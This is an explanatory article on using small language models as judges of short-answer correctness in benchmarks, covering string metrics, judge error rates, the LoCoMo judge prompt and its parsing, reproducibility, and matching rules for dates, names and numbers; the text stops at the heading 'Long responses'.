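# Small language models as judges of short-answer correctness

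## Why short answers are graded by a model

Short-answer benchmarks test language models with questions that have brief, known answers, such as a name, a date or a quantity. Researchers put the questions to a model, or to a larger system built around one, and report the share it gets right. For years, evaluators marked the answers with a few lines of string-comparison code. Many now use a second language model, called the judge, and often pick a small, cheap one.

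The judge receives the question, the reference answer (the answer the benchmark treats as right, also called the gold answer) and the response (the answer from the system under test). It returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference answer, c the response and v the verdict. The judge does not have to know the answer itself, because it only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to the reference answer, given the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish this task from one in which a model sees only the question and the response and must work out whether the response is true.

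That sounds like a job for ordinary code, and if right responses always repeated the reference answer word for word, it would be.

### Three ways to compare strings

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that research on question answering still relied almost exclusively on exact match and word-overlap F1. Both remain in use, along with substring match, a looser, related measure.

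Exact match is the strictest metric. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a widely used reading-comprehension dataset, defined it as the percentage of predictions identical to any one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Evaluators usually also lowercase the text and collapse spaces, as *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark of document understanding, describes. Exact match almost never accepts a wrong response, and *CLEV* (2025) reports false positive rates of 0 to 0.7% across tasks. Its errors are mostly right responses that it rejects. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) marked 1,688 responses by hand and found 102 right ones that exact match had rejected, over differences such as "12 PM" and "12 noon" or "Mount Everest" and "Mt. Everest". A longer list of reference answers helps, but somebody has to write it, and no list covers every phrasing.

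Substring match, or containment, accepts any response that contains the reference answer, so it can handle responses written in full sentences. In its simplest form, it also accepts accidental matches, such as "Oman" in "Romania". For this reason, *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) counts only complete words and phrases. Matching whole words does not solve the problem of negation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gives the example of "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which is marked correct when the reference answer is Edward Hopper. Differences in word order also cause errors. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference answer is "8 September 2010" and the response is a sentence ending in "September 8, 2010". Exact match and substring match both reject this response, even though the date is the same.

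Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. The code treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and counts the words they share. Precision is that count divided by the number of words in the response, and recall is the same count divided by the number of words in the reference answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a worked example from Li and colleagues, the reference answer is "World Health Organization global public health leader" (seven words) and the response is "WHO global leader" (three words). They share two words, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.4. The code cannot match "WHO" to the name it abbreviates.

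When two answers share no words, their F1 is zero even if they mean the same thing. Saparina and Lapata (2025) describe such a case in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, using a passage on the history of Silesia. To the question of which other state ruled the region, one answer is "The early Polish state" and another is "Poland". A human reader takes these as the same answer, but their F1 is zero. F1 can also be high for answers that differ in meaning, because a single word can reverse an answer or remove its content. The following pairs from Bulian and colleagues are examples.

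| What the question asks | Reference answer | Response | F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806 | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0.0 | Yes |
| How far sea levels will rise by 2100 | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.0 | Yes |
| Which teachers are retiring the most | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 | Yes |
| What marks Southern California's weather, besides sun | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
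| How two complexity classes, NP and co-NP, are related | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

An evaluator needs a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict, but no cut-off sorts these five pairs correctly. Li and colleagues tried three cut-offs on their 1,688 responses. The F1 verdicts differed from the human marks 303 times at 0.3, 51 times at 0.5 and 100 times at 0.7. The 0.5 cut-off did fairly well, but an evaluator cannot know which cut-off is best without marking a sample by hand.

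### What string matching does to a score

String matching errors lower some systems' scores far more than others, mainly because some systems write longer answers. This distorts comparisons between systems, whereas an error that lowered every score by the same number of points would do little harm to them.

*Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) illustrates the effect with the reference answer "Sweden". The response "Sweden" gets an F1 of 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" gets 0.40 (or 0.50 if the article is dropped first, as SQuAD does). The same paper also tested the effect on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. GPT-4o mini answered the questions with the conversation in its context, and only the prompt telling it how to answer changed. Average F1 was 18.7% with one published prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that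 asked for terse answers. Answering style alone therefore raised the score by 34 points, a gain that could be mistaken for a major improvement in a memory system.

Response length can even reverse a finding when answers are graded by string metrics. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models between one and five documents containing the answer to a question. When the documents came from different genres, a judge marked more responses correct as the number of documents rose. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 0.726 with one document to 0.878 with five. Exact match and F1 drifted down over the same range because the responses grew longer, so the string metrics alone would have suggested that extra documents hurt. Across all 171,228 responses, the judge rejected none that matched the reference answer exactly and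 accepted a further 32.0% that did not. Some of those acceptances may be mistakes, although the judge's verdicts closely tracked the share of reference words found in the responses.

String-based scoring can understate a model's accuracy and change its rank. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) compared string-based scoring with labels from a large model, using responses from 36 models on 15 tasks. The large model agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On tasks where the answer lies in a given passage, string-based scoring put accuracy between 12 and 31 points too low for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models tabulated in the paper. Failure to follow the required answer format explains only part of this gap. Gemma-3 4B followed the format almost perfectly and still lost 30.8 points, nearly all of them at the step that compares its answer with the reference. On multiple-choice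 tasks, string-based scoring lowered Qwen-3 32B by about 18 places in the ranking and raised the much smaller Gemma-3 4B by about six.

The largest gap between exact match and a model judge comes from Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. On HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts, exact match gave Mixtral 8x7B a score of 7.1%, while Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judge, accepted 89.0% of the same responses. Neither figure is necessarily the true accuracy, but in that study exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with human labels and F1 only 0.40, and every judge tested correlated more strongly than either.

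Some researchers have nonetheless kept string metrics after finding problems with their judges. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) reports no judge scores. When its judge rescored the same 50 outputs 20 times, accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.38, and the judging protocol marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the system. Tran had planned to use a judge alongside containment, but the judge fell short of a validation threshold set in advance, so containment stayed the main measure. String metrics return the same number on every run, but the figures above show that this number can be far too low. The two cases are better read as a warning against using an unchecked judge than as an argument for string metrics.

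### Answer equivalence

What the string metrics approximate is a relation between two answers, and it needs a definition that people can apply consistently. Bulian and colleagues supplied one, which they call answer equivalence. A response is good in place of the reference answer if it meets two conditions, both read in the light of the question and the source passage:

- it contains at least the same relevant information as the reference answer and omits none of it;
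- it adds no misleading information and no excess of superfluous information.

The relation between a response and the reference answer is asymmetric. One question asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency. The reference answer was "HIV/AIDS", and a system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication". Raters accepted this response because it adds useful information. If the two answers were swapped, the shorter one would omit relevant information and fail the first condition. F1 does not reflect this difference because its value is the same in either order. Equivalence also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can stand for "secondary school teachers" only because the question already asked about teachers.

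To see how often this relation holds where strings differ, Bulian and colleagues collected several systems' answers to SQuAD questions, removed the exact matches and showed the rest to human raters. Raters first decided whether the response was a completely different answer. If it was not, they decided whether it conveyed at least the same information as the reference answer without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading. The study gathered 23,260 ratings on 17,655 examples. Raters judged 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches to be equivalent. Where several people rated the same pair, any two agreed 92% of the time, so the definition seems workable.

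More than half of the answers that exact match would have marked wrong were therefore correct. The correction was larger for some systems than for others. Human ratings raised the score of BiDAF, an older system, from 71.6% to 83.3%, and that of Luke, then at the top of the SQuAD leaderboard, from 89.8% to 96.8%. These systems copied their answers out of a passage, which kept the wording close to the reference. String matching is less reliable for models that compose their own answers. Kamalloo and Dziri (2023) report in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* that the longer responses of such models make matching even harder, and they attribute more than half of its failures to semantically equivalent answers. Bulian and colleagues also trained a small classifier on their ratings. It agreed with raters on about 90% of test pairs, compared with 76%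 for F1.

### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge makes two kinds of mistakes. It makes a false acceptance (a false positive) when it labels a wrong response correct, and a false rejection (a false negative) when it labels a right response wrong.

In an invented example, a system gives 100 responses, of which 60 are right according to careful human marking. The judge accepts 57 of the 60 right responses and 8 of the 40 wrong ones.

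| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is right | 57 | 3 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Response is wrong | 8 (false acceptances) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of right responses that the judge labels correct, here 57/60 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of wrong responses that it labels wrong, here 32/40 = 0.80. The raw score, which a benchmark would normally report, is the share of all responses that the judge labels correct, here 65%, five points above the true 60%. Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the human marks, here (57 + 32)/100 = 89%.

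Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The judge labels 65% of responses correct, and 60% of them are right. If its labels had nothing to do with the responses, judge and human would still both choose "correct" in 0.65 × 0.60 = 39% of cases and both choose "wrong" in 0.35 × 0.40 = 14%, which makes 53% in all. Cohen's kappa removes this part:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.89 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.77

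A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measured an average kappa of 0.801 between pairs of human annotators.

None of these numbers can replace the others. In the example, a judge with five false acceptances and five false rejections would give a raw score of exactly 60%, which would look perfect despite its ten errors. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 responses to questions about perovskite solar cells, using computed answers as the truth. Qwen3-14B agreed with the truth 88.4% of the time, almost the same as the invented judge, but its kappa was only 0.67. About four in five of those responses were wrong, and such an uneven mix makes chance agreement high. The gap was larger in Saparina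 and Lapata's study, where three people checked whether the model's interpretations fitted its answers. All three agreed on 81% of the pairs, but a version of kappa for several raters was only 0.30 because over 90% of the judgments were positive.

The solar-cell study also suggests how much judging errors can change a published score. The raw score was 20.1% when the judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a large commercial model that made almost no judging mistakes. It was 32.5% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, which accepted 17.0% of wrong responses and rejected 7.3% of right ones. Because most responses were wrong, a moderate rate of false acceptance was enough to inflate the score by more than half.

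### Why the judges are small

"Small" here means open models with up to about 14 billion parameters (the numerical weights a model learns in training) and low-priced commercial models such as GPT-4o mini. This includes both Qwen3 models in the solar-cell study but not the 32-billion-parameter judge that Ross and colleagues used.

Evaluators turned to such models largely because human marking, though the most trustworthy method, is the most expensive at scale. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six used human labels of correctness, while 26 used a model as judge. A large model costs less than a person, but the cost still grows with every system, setting and rerun, and a single study can require more than 170,000 verdicts, as Ross and colleagues' did. Li and colleagues were already complaining in 2024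 that model-based scorers were large and often expensive.

Small models are now routinely used as judges. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a paper on answering questions from retrieved documents, uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct for large-scale grading, and *MUDDLE* uses gpt-5.4-nano at its lowest reasoning setting. Saparina and Lapata chose the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 because it was fast and cheap, after finding that its judgment accuracy differed from that of the 235-billion-parameter version by an average of 1.4%. The smaller model tended to be too strict, rejecting unusual rewordings of correct answers.

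A small model may be enough because comparing two answers is often easier than producing one. On competition mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, given the reference answer, reached 0.97 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters but no reference answer, reached 0.72. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, though, and the solar-cell results show that small judges can do much worse on other material. Evaluators can find out whether a small judge works on their own material only by checking it against human marks. Of the 61 papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey that relied on automated marking, 14 had made that check.

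## How one judging call turns a prompt into a label

A judge's verdict depends on the model, its settings, the prompt and the code that reads the reply, so checking a judge against human marks tests only that particular setup. The LoCoMo prompt, which many papers on AI memory systems use to score answers about long conversations, shows how these parts work together.

LoCoMo consists of ten conversations of about 26,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a memory system of the same name, left out the benchmark's adversarial questions because they had no reference answers. Later papers commonly do the same, which leaves 1,540 questions.

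### One call from start to finish

In one LoCoMo conversation, a speaker called Caroline writes on 8 May 2023 about going to a support group "yesterday". Suppose a question asks when Caroline went. The reference answer is "7 May 2023", and a memory system responds, "She attended the group on May 7th, 2023." A script inserts these three texts into a template and sends the result to the judge. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, print such a template. It has six parts:

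1. **Role.** A system message, which comes before the main text, describes the judge as an "expert grader" who compares answers with a gold standard.
2. **Task and inputs.** The judge must label an answer CORRECT or WRONG. It will receive a question that one user put to another, a "gold" answer and a generated answer.
3. **Worked example.** A question about a souvenir from Hawaii has the gold answer "A shell necklace", which shows how short reference answers usually are.
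4. **Matching rules.** The judge should be generous with long responses and with dates in another format.
5. **The real case.** The question, reference answer and response follow.
6. **Output.** The judge should explain its reasoning in one sentence and finish with one of the two labels, never both. A last line asks for just the label in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily.

The judge might reply with a sentence noting that the two dates are the same, followed by `{"label": "CORRECT"}`. The script reads the label in braces and stores a 1 for CORRECT or a 0 for WRONG. The raw score is the average of these numbers. The prompt doesn't include the conversation, so the judge cannot check whether Caroline went on 7 May.

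The output instructions are inconsistent. One calls for an explanation that ends in a bare word, and the next calls for only a JSON label, so a judge could reasonably follow either.

### Where the prompt came from

The conflict arose when one team adapted another team's prompt. The earliest version is in *MemGPT* (2023), a paper on a system that moves information in and out of a model's limited context. Its judge checked whether a chatbot remembered earlier chats. The prompt already contained the Hawaii question, followed by six sample responses, three correct and three wrong. One correct response listed a surfboard, a mug, a necklace and some coasters, and one wrong response was the same list without the necklace. The judge was told to end its reply with a plain CORRECT or WRONG, and warned that using both words would "break the evaluation script".

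Chhikara and colleagues say they based their prompt on this one. They kept the task description, the Hawaii question, the request for an explanation and the original ending, including its warning about the script. They added the rule about dates and the JSON line. They also kept the general instruction to accept an answer that "touches on the same topic", but dropped all six sample responses, which had shown how generous the judge should be. In those samples, a response about Hawaiian souvenirs was wrong if it left out the necklace.

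Papers from August to November 2026 still use this prompt or a close variant, often with GPT-4o mini. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) keeps nearly the same wording, and *AIM* (2026) copies Mem0's experimental setup. *Total Recall at What Cost?* (2026) runs the prompt on gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model. *EnSIMem* (2026) condenses the prompt to a few sentences, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ERSkill*, ask for a score of 1 or 0 instead of the label. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) calls it the "official LoCoMo prompt", although much of the prompt's text is older than LoCoMo, which appeared in 2024.

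Some LoCoMo scores come from other prompts. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses GPT-4o mini but follows the prompt of another memory system, Memory-R1.

Keeping an old judge in principle makes new scores easier to compare with published ones, but the judge can then be much older than the systems it grades. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna builds the memories and writes the answers in the main comparison, while GPT-4o mini grades the answers. The paper acknowledges that its judges were not systematically calibrated against people.

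### What each design choice changes

The LoCoMo prompt includes the question. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) shows its judge only the reference answer and the response, even though the system message tells it to decide whether the response answers the question. This makes some cases impossible to decide. Suppose the reference answer is "7 May 2023" and the response about Caroline is "She went to the support group on 7 May 2023 and spoke at a school in June." The judge cannot determine which event the question was about. The same prompt allows "harmless omissions", but whether an omission is harmless also depends on the question.

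**Reference answers.** LoCoMo supplies one reference answer per question. Other datasets supply several, and the human raters in *Judging the Judges* (2024) had to accept a response equivalent to any of them. A longer list of reference answers lets the judge accept more valid answers without being more lenient.

The script may also edit the reference answer before passing it to the judge. *Recall What Is Missing* (2026), which takes its prompt from Mem0's code, describes a script that keeps only the part of the reference answer before the first semicolon for open-domain questions. If a reference answer read "Probably not; she prefers the mountains", the judge would receive only "Probably not" and could accept a response that gave a different reason. The code also offers an optional template that adds the conversation messages containing the answer. These messages might help a judge detect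 that the reference answer is wrong, but the default template leaves them out.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so an explanation can influence the label if it comes first but can only justify it if it comes afterwards. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* asks for the score first and a brief rationale second. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) uses the opposite order in JSON, with a "reasoning" field followed by a true-or-false "correct" field. *EnSIMem* asks for the label alone. A judge that obeys the last line of the standard LoCoMo prompt will skip the explanation, so a reader cannot tell whether the judge explained itself.

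Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should give the same verdict each time. *EnSIMem* uses temperature zero and also fixes the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Neither setting guarantees identical results. Bao and colleagues note that hosted models can change and that replies can vary even at temperature zero. Mem0's documentation page *Memory Evaluation* gives its scores a margin of one point either way because of judge inconsistency.

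Many evaluators therefore call the judge several times. Chhikara and colleagues ran ten evaluations and reported the mean and standard deviation, while *AIM* ran one and warned that its results might be noisy. Bao and colleagues average three verdicts per response. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization* also makes three calls but takes the majority verdict, and this can produce a different score. If a judge accepts a response with probability p and the calls are independent, the average verdict is expected to be p. The chance that at least two of three calls accept it is

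3p² − 2p³.

If a judge returns CORRECT with probability 0.8 on each call, the majority of three independent calls is CORRECT with probability 0.896. If the probability on each call is 0.2, the majority is CORRECT with probability 0.104. Majority voting therefore pushes borderline cases towards the verdict the judge already returns more often. Temperature zero has a similar effect when the judge returns only a label, because the judge returns CORRECT every time if that label is even slightly more probable. Repeating the call reduces random variation but does not correct a mistake the judge makes on every call.

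### Getting the label out of the reply

*MemGPT* used a prompt that required a bare word at the end of the reply. A script that searches for this word can misread the reply if the explanation also mentions the other label. JSON puts the label in a fixed place, so the script can ignore the text around it, but a missing brace or a misspelled key can make the label unreadable. Some providers offer a setting that restricts output to valid JSON. Bao and colleagues relied on the prompt instead.

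Their parser, the code that extracts the label, first looks for an object in braces inside a code block. If it finds none, it searches the rest of the reply for braces containing a "label" key and a text value. Failing that, it tries to read the whole reply as JSON. It then removes spaces around the label, converts it to capitals and awards a point only if the result is exactly CORRECT. These invented replies show the consequences:

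| Reply from the judge | Stored score |
|---|---|
| An explanation, then `{"label": "CORRECT"}` | 1 |
| `{"label": " correct "}` | 1 |
| `{"label": "WRONG"}` | 0 |
| `CORRECT` | 0 |
| `{"label": "CORRECT"` with no closing brace | 0 |
| `{"verdict": "CORRECT"}` | 0 |
| No reply, because the request failed | 0 |

A bare CORRECT scores 0, even though one line of the prompt says to finish with that word. The script does not retry after a format failure. These failures can only lower the score, since a WRONG that the script cannot parse would score 0 anyway.

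The size of this effect is unknown because the stored records contain only ones and zeros. A zero may mean that the judge found the answer wrong, that the parser could not read the label or that the request failed. Bao and colleagues disclose this ambiguity and report 505, 291, 502 and 252 zeros in four configurations of 4,620 verdicts each. Any number of these zeros, from none to all, could be format failures.

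Even a low failure rate could matter. The configuration with 505 zeros scored 89.07%, 0.95 points ahead of MemMachine, the closest competing memory system. If 46 of those zeros (1% of all verdicts) were failures, leaving them out would raise the score to 89.97%, a gain almost as large as the lead.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* treats failed requests and invalid labels as unresolved, not as wrong answers. Suppose 100 calls produce 80 CORRECT labels, 15 WRONG labels and 5 unreadable replies. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong gives an accuracy of 80%, while dropping them gives 84.2%. Asking the judge again is better than either, because it can recover the missing verdict. The paper also limits replies to 300 tokens. Any such limit can cause failures if a long explanation uses up the tokens before the judge reaches the label.

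### What a reproducible score requires

Published LoCoMo scores for the same system vary widely. Bao and colleagues collected three overall scores for Zep, a memory system, from earlier papers in which GPT-4o mini wrote the answers: 58.50, 65.99 and 81.06. The two papers with the lower Zep scores also tested a model that received the whole conversation and no memory system, and their results for it were almost the same, at 72.30 and 72.90. Differences in how these two papers set up Zep are therefore a more likely explanation than judging for the gap between their Zep scores, but readers need details of both the setup and the judging to be sure. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports that independent researchers have also failed to reproduce results for several memory systems.

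Individual verdicts can also expose reporting errors. Chhikara and colleagues gave Mem0 an overall score of 66.88, but when Bao and colleagues weighted its four category scores by the number of questions in each, they got 62.14. The paper's category names are probably mixed up. The published total comes out exactly if the "open-domain" score belongs to the 841 single-hop questions, the "single-hop" score to the 282 multi-hop questions and the "multi-hop" score to the 96 open-domain questions:

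(72.93 × 841 + 67.13 × 282 + 55.51 × 321 + 51.15 × 96) / 1,540 = 66.88

The same reassignment reproduces the total of 68.44 for Mem0's graph-based variant. A file of verdicts with category labels would have made this inference unnecessary.

The audit by penfieldlabs proposes a minimum list of details to publish, including the answering prompt, judge model, judge prompt, number of runs and standard deviation. The cases above call for a longer list:

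- the exact version of the judge model, such as GPT-4o-mini-2024-07-18, and the date of the run;
- the full system and user messages, including any evidence shown to the judge;
- any changes the script makes to the question, reference answer or response before judging;
- the temperature, seed, reply limit and any setting that enforces JSON;
- the number of calls per response, the rule for combining them and the spread between runs;
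- the parser's code, its treatment of unreadable replies and failed requests, and the number of each;
- for memory systems, the method of storing conversations, the embedding model used to search them and the prompt for writing answers;
- every question, category, reference answer and response, together with the judge's unedited reply.

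## Matching rules for dates, numbers, names and long answers

Matching rules are the instructions in a judge's prompt that specify which differences from the reference answer to accept. These rules can change the score even if the same model judges both times. For example, if the reference answer is "7 May 2023", the answer "May 2023" can get full credit under one prompt and none under another.

The LoCoMo prompt is one of several written for memory systems. LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, has separate prompts for different kinds of question. Other prompts come from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, corrected reference answers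 and rewrote several of the prompt's rules. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results, adapted the SimpleQA prompt for GPT-4o mini. Haas and colleagues used the larger GPT-4.1 as their judge, but an evaluator can put the same rules in a small judge's prompt.

### Dates

The date rule in the LoCoMo prompt accepts dates in a different format, so "May 7th" matches "7 May". It also accepts relative expressions such as "last Tuesday" or "next month". In both cases, the response must refer to "the same date or time period" as the reference answer.

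A judge can easily compare dates in different formats, but relative dates are harder. To know which date "last Tuesday" refers to, the reader must know when it was said, and the judge's prompt includes neither the conversation nor its date. If a memory system answers the question about Caroline's support group with "yesterday", the word she used on 8 May 2023, the judge cannot work out that this means 7 May. It could work out the date from "the day before 8 May 2023".

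The phrase "time period" also doesn't specify how precise a date must be. May 2023 contains 7 May, but it is not the same period. Chen and colleagues, who graded LoCoMo answers with GPT-4o mini, report a response that placed an event in the last week before 6 June 2023, "likely late May to early June 2023". The judge and a human annotator both accepted it, and that verdict may well be right.

LongMemEval's main prompt, which Chen and colleagues reprint in adapted form, has no date rule. The judge accepts a response that is equivalent to the reference answer or contains all the steps needed to reach it. It rejects a response with only "a subset of the information" required, so "May 2023" should fail if the reference answer also gives the day. The prompt for questions about time adds that the judge should not penalize a count of days, weeks or months that is off by one, so 19 days is also correct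 if the reference answer is 18 days.

This concession is reasonable because the period from 1 May to 19 May lasts 18 days if one subtracts the dates and 19 if one counts both ends. However, an error of one matters more when the number is small. The rule accepts 19 days instead of 18, an error of less than 6%, but it also accepts two months instead of one, which doubles the figure. It applies only to counts, so it does not allow "8 May 2023" when the reference answer is 7 May 2023, although a judge could easily misread it that way.

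Haas and colleagues allow a similar margin but write it into individual reference answers. For a question about how long P. N. Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India, the reference answer is 1 year and 161 days, with an accepted range of 160 to 162 days. The original judge rejected a response of 1 year and 162 days, and the revised one accepted it.

SimpleQA's prompt has no date rule either, even though 32.8% of the benchmark's answers are dates. Wei and colleagues dealt with precision when they collected the questions, by requiring annotators to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when". One question asks for the day, month and year a Colombian municipality was created (28 November 1968), while another asks only for the year a different municipality was founded (1816). The judge can then read the required precision from the question.

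This works only if the reference answer is as precise as the question requires. Haas and colleagues found some date answers too specific and others not specific enough, and corrected them from the sources. People also overlook precision when they answer. Wei and colleagues had another annotator answer 1,000 of the questions and found that 41 of those answers were wrong. Seven of the 41 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.

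### Names, places and details the question implies

Reference answers often contain more than a person would say in reply. Under the SimpleQA prompt, a response needs to supply only what the question asks for. One example question asks in which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* two characters legally marry. The reference answer gives the season, the episode number and the title, but a response with either the numbers or the title is correct.

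The judge should also accept an answer that omits details a reader can fill in from the question. "San Francisco" is enough for "San Francisco, California" if the question asks for a city. "Michelle" is enough for "Michelle Obama" if the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Raters in a study by Bulian and colleagues accepted "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers" for the same reason.

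The rule is harder to apply when the question asks for a full name. One SimpleQA question asks for the first and last name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. The answer is Akiko Kumahira, so "Akiko" alone is incomplete. Another asks for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, and the reference answer is "Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo". A judge that treated the missing "Pablo" and "Perdomo" as a harmless omission would accept "Juan Guzmán", which only repeats the name given in the question.

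The SimpleQA prompt also allows typos in a person's name "if it's clearly the same name", such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". But the judge can use only the spelling to decide. If the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno", then "Michoi Sugeno" is almost certainly a typo, but "Michiko Sugeno" could be a typo or a different person, because Michiko is also a Japanese given name. The rule covers only people, so the judge has no instructions for a misspelled town or film title.

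When Pham and colleagues adapted the prompt, they kept the rule about omissions and the San Francisco example but left out the typo rule and the Michelle example. The adapted prompt still includes a general instruction that only meaning matters, so whether a misspelled name is marked correct depends on how the judge applies that instruction.

### Numbers

A response can also leave out units if the question supplies them. In the SimpleQA prompt's example, the question is about a person's height in metres and the reference answer is "1.73 m". The judge is told to accept "1.75" because the question already mentions metres. But the same prompt requires a response to be correct "to the last significant figure" of the reference answer, and 1.75 fails that rule.

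The last significant figure is the last digit that carries information about the size of a number. In the prompt's main example, "120k", it is the 2, which stands for tens of thousands. A response is correct if it rounds to 120k, so the judge should accept 124k and 115k and reject 113k. In 8,282, the last significant figure is the final 2, so only 8,282 is correct. The permitted error, about 4% for 120k and zero for 8,282, therefore depends on how somebody happened to write the reference answer.

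Round numbers are ambiguous under this rule. One question asks how many stars per hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913, and the reference answer is 200. A response of 180 rounds to 200 if only the 2 is significant, but not if the zeros are significant too. Haas and colleagues found this response by running the original judge ten times on each response at a high temperature (2.0) and reading the responses whose verdicts varied most. Approximate answers to numeric questions recurred among them.

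They therefore removed the rule about significant figures and wrote an accepted range into the reference answers. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 54 United Nations missions, agencies, funds and programmes in 2019. The reference answer is still 8,282, but it now comes with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, which is 1% either way:

8,282 × 0.99 ≈ 8,199

8,282 × 1.01 ≈ 8,365

A response of 8,333 was wrong under the old rule and is correct under the new one. The judge now only has to find the number in the response and check whether it lies between two others, which should be easier for a small model than working out which digits are significant.

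The width of the range depends on the kind of number:

| Kind of number | Accepted error | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 (44%) |
| Medium quantities, generally from 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 (42%) |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 (6%) |
| Identifiers, codes and data errors | Outside the scheme | 16 (8%) |

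These categories are guidelines, and some of the published ranges depart from them. The range for a 105 km cycle race is 103 to 107 km, almost 2% either way. The range for the longitude of Lilongwe, 33.7738 degrees, is 33.7586 to 33.8022. A 1% margin would have allowed an error of a third of a degree, or more than 30 km. Applying the categories strictly would also make the allowed error jump at 10,000, from 100 for a reference answer of 10,000 to 505 for one of 10,100.

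The new rule is more lenient with precise reference answers but can be stricter with rounded ones. For the 120k example, the revised prompt accepts 118k to 122k, which excludes 124k and 115k, two responses that were correct under the original prompt. For the height of 1.73 m, it accepts 1.72 to 1.74 m, and Haas and colleagues changed the sample response from 1.75 to 1.74.

A question about Edinburgh Castle shows both the benefit and the drawback of a wide range. The reference answer is 2,111,578 visitors in 2018. The original judge rejected a response of 2,111,532, which is only 46 too low. The revised judge accepts it because the new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. But the revised judge would also accept an answer that is wrong by 100,000, even though the question is about the "exact number" of visitors.

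A range also helps little when the sources disagree about the answer. Before adding the ranges, Haas and colleagues checked whether the sources for each numeric question agreed with the reference answer to within 5%. They removed 44 questions that failed, leaving 1,073 questions of all types.

On those 1,073 questions, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 56.5 to 58.4. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, not a measure of word overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost 99% of the questions in the final benchmark, so its F1 is nearly the same as its accuracy. The 1.9-point gain therefore corresponds to about 20 questions, or roughly one in ten of the numeric ones. By comparison, only 0.4 points separate GPT-5 and o3, which came second and third on the final benchmark. The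 estimated gain comes from one model, and some of it could be chance if the model answered the questions again for the second score.

Pham and colleagues dropped the rule about significant figures without adding ranges. One of their questions requires calculating university tuition fees, and the reference answer is $14,746. GPT-4o mini has to decide without guidance whether $14,700 is close enough.

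### Long responses

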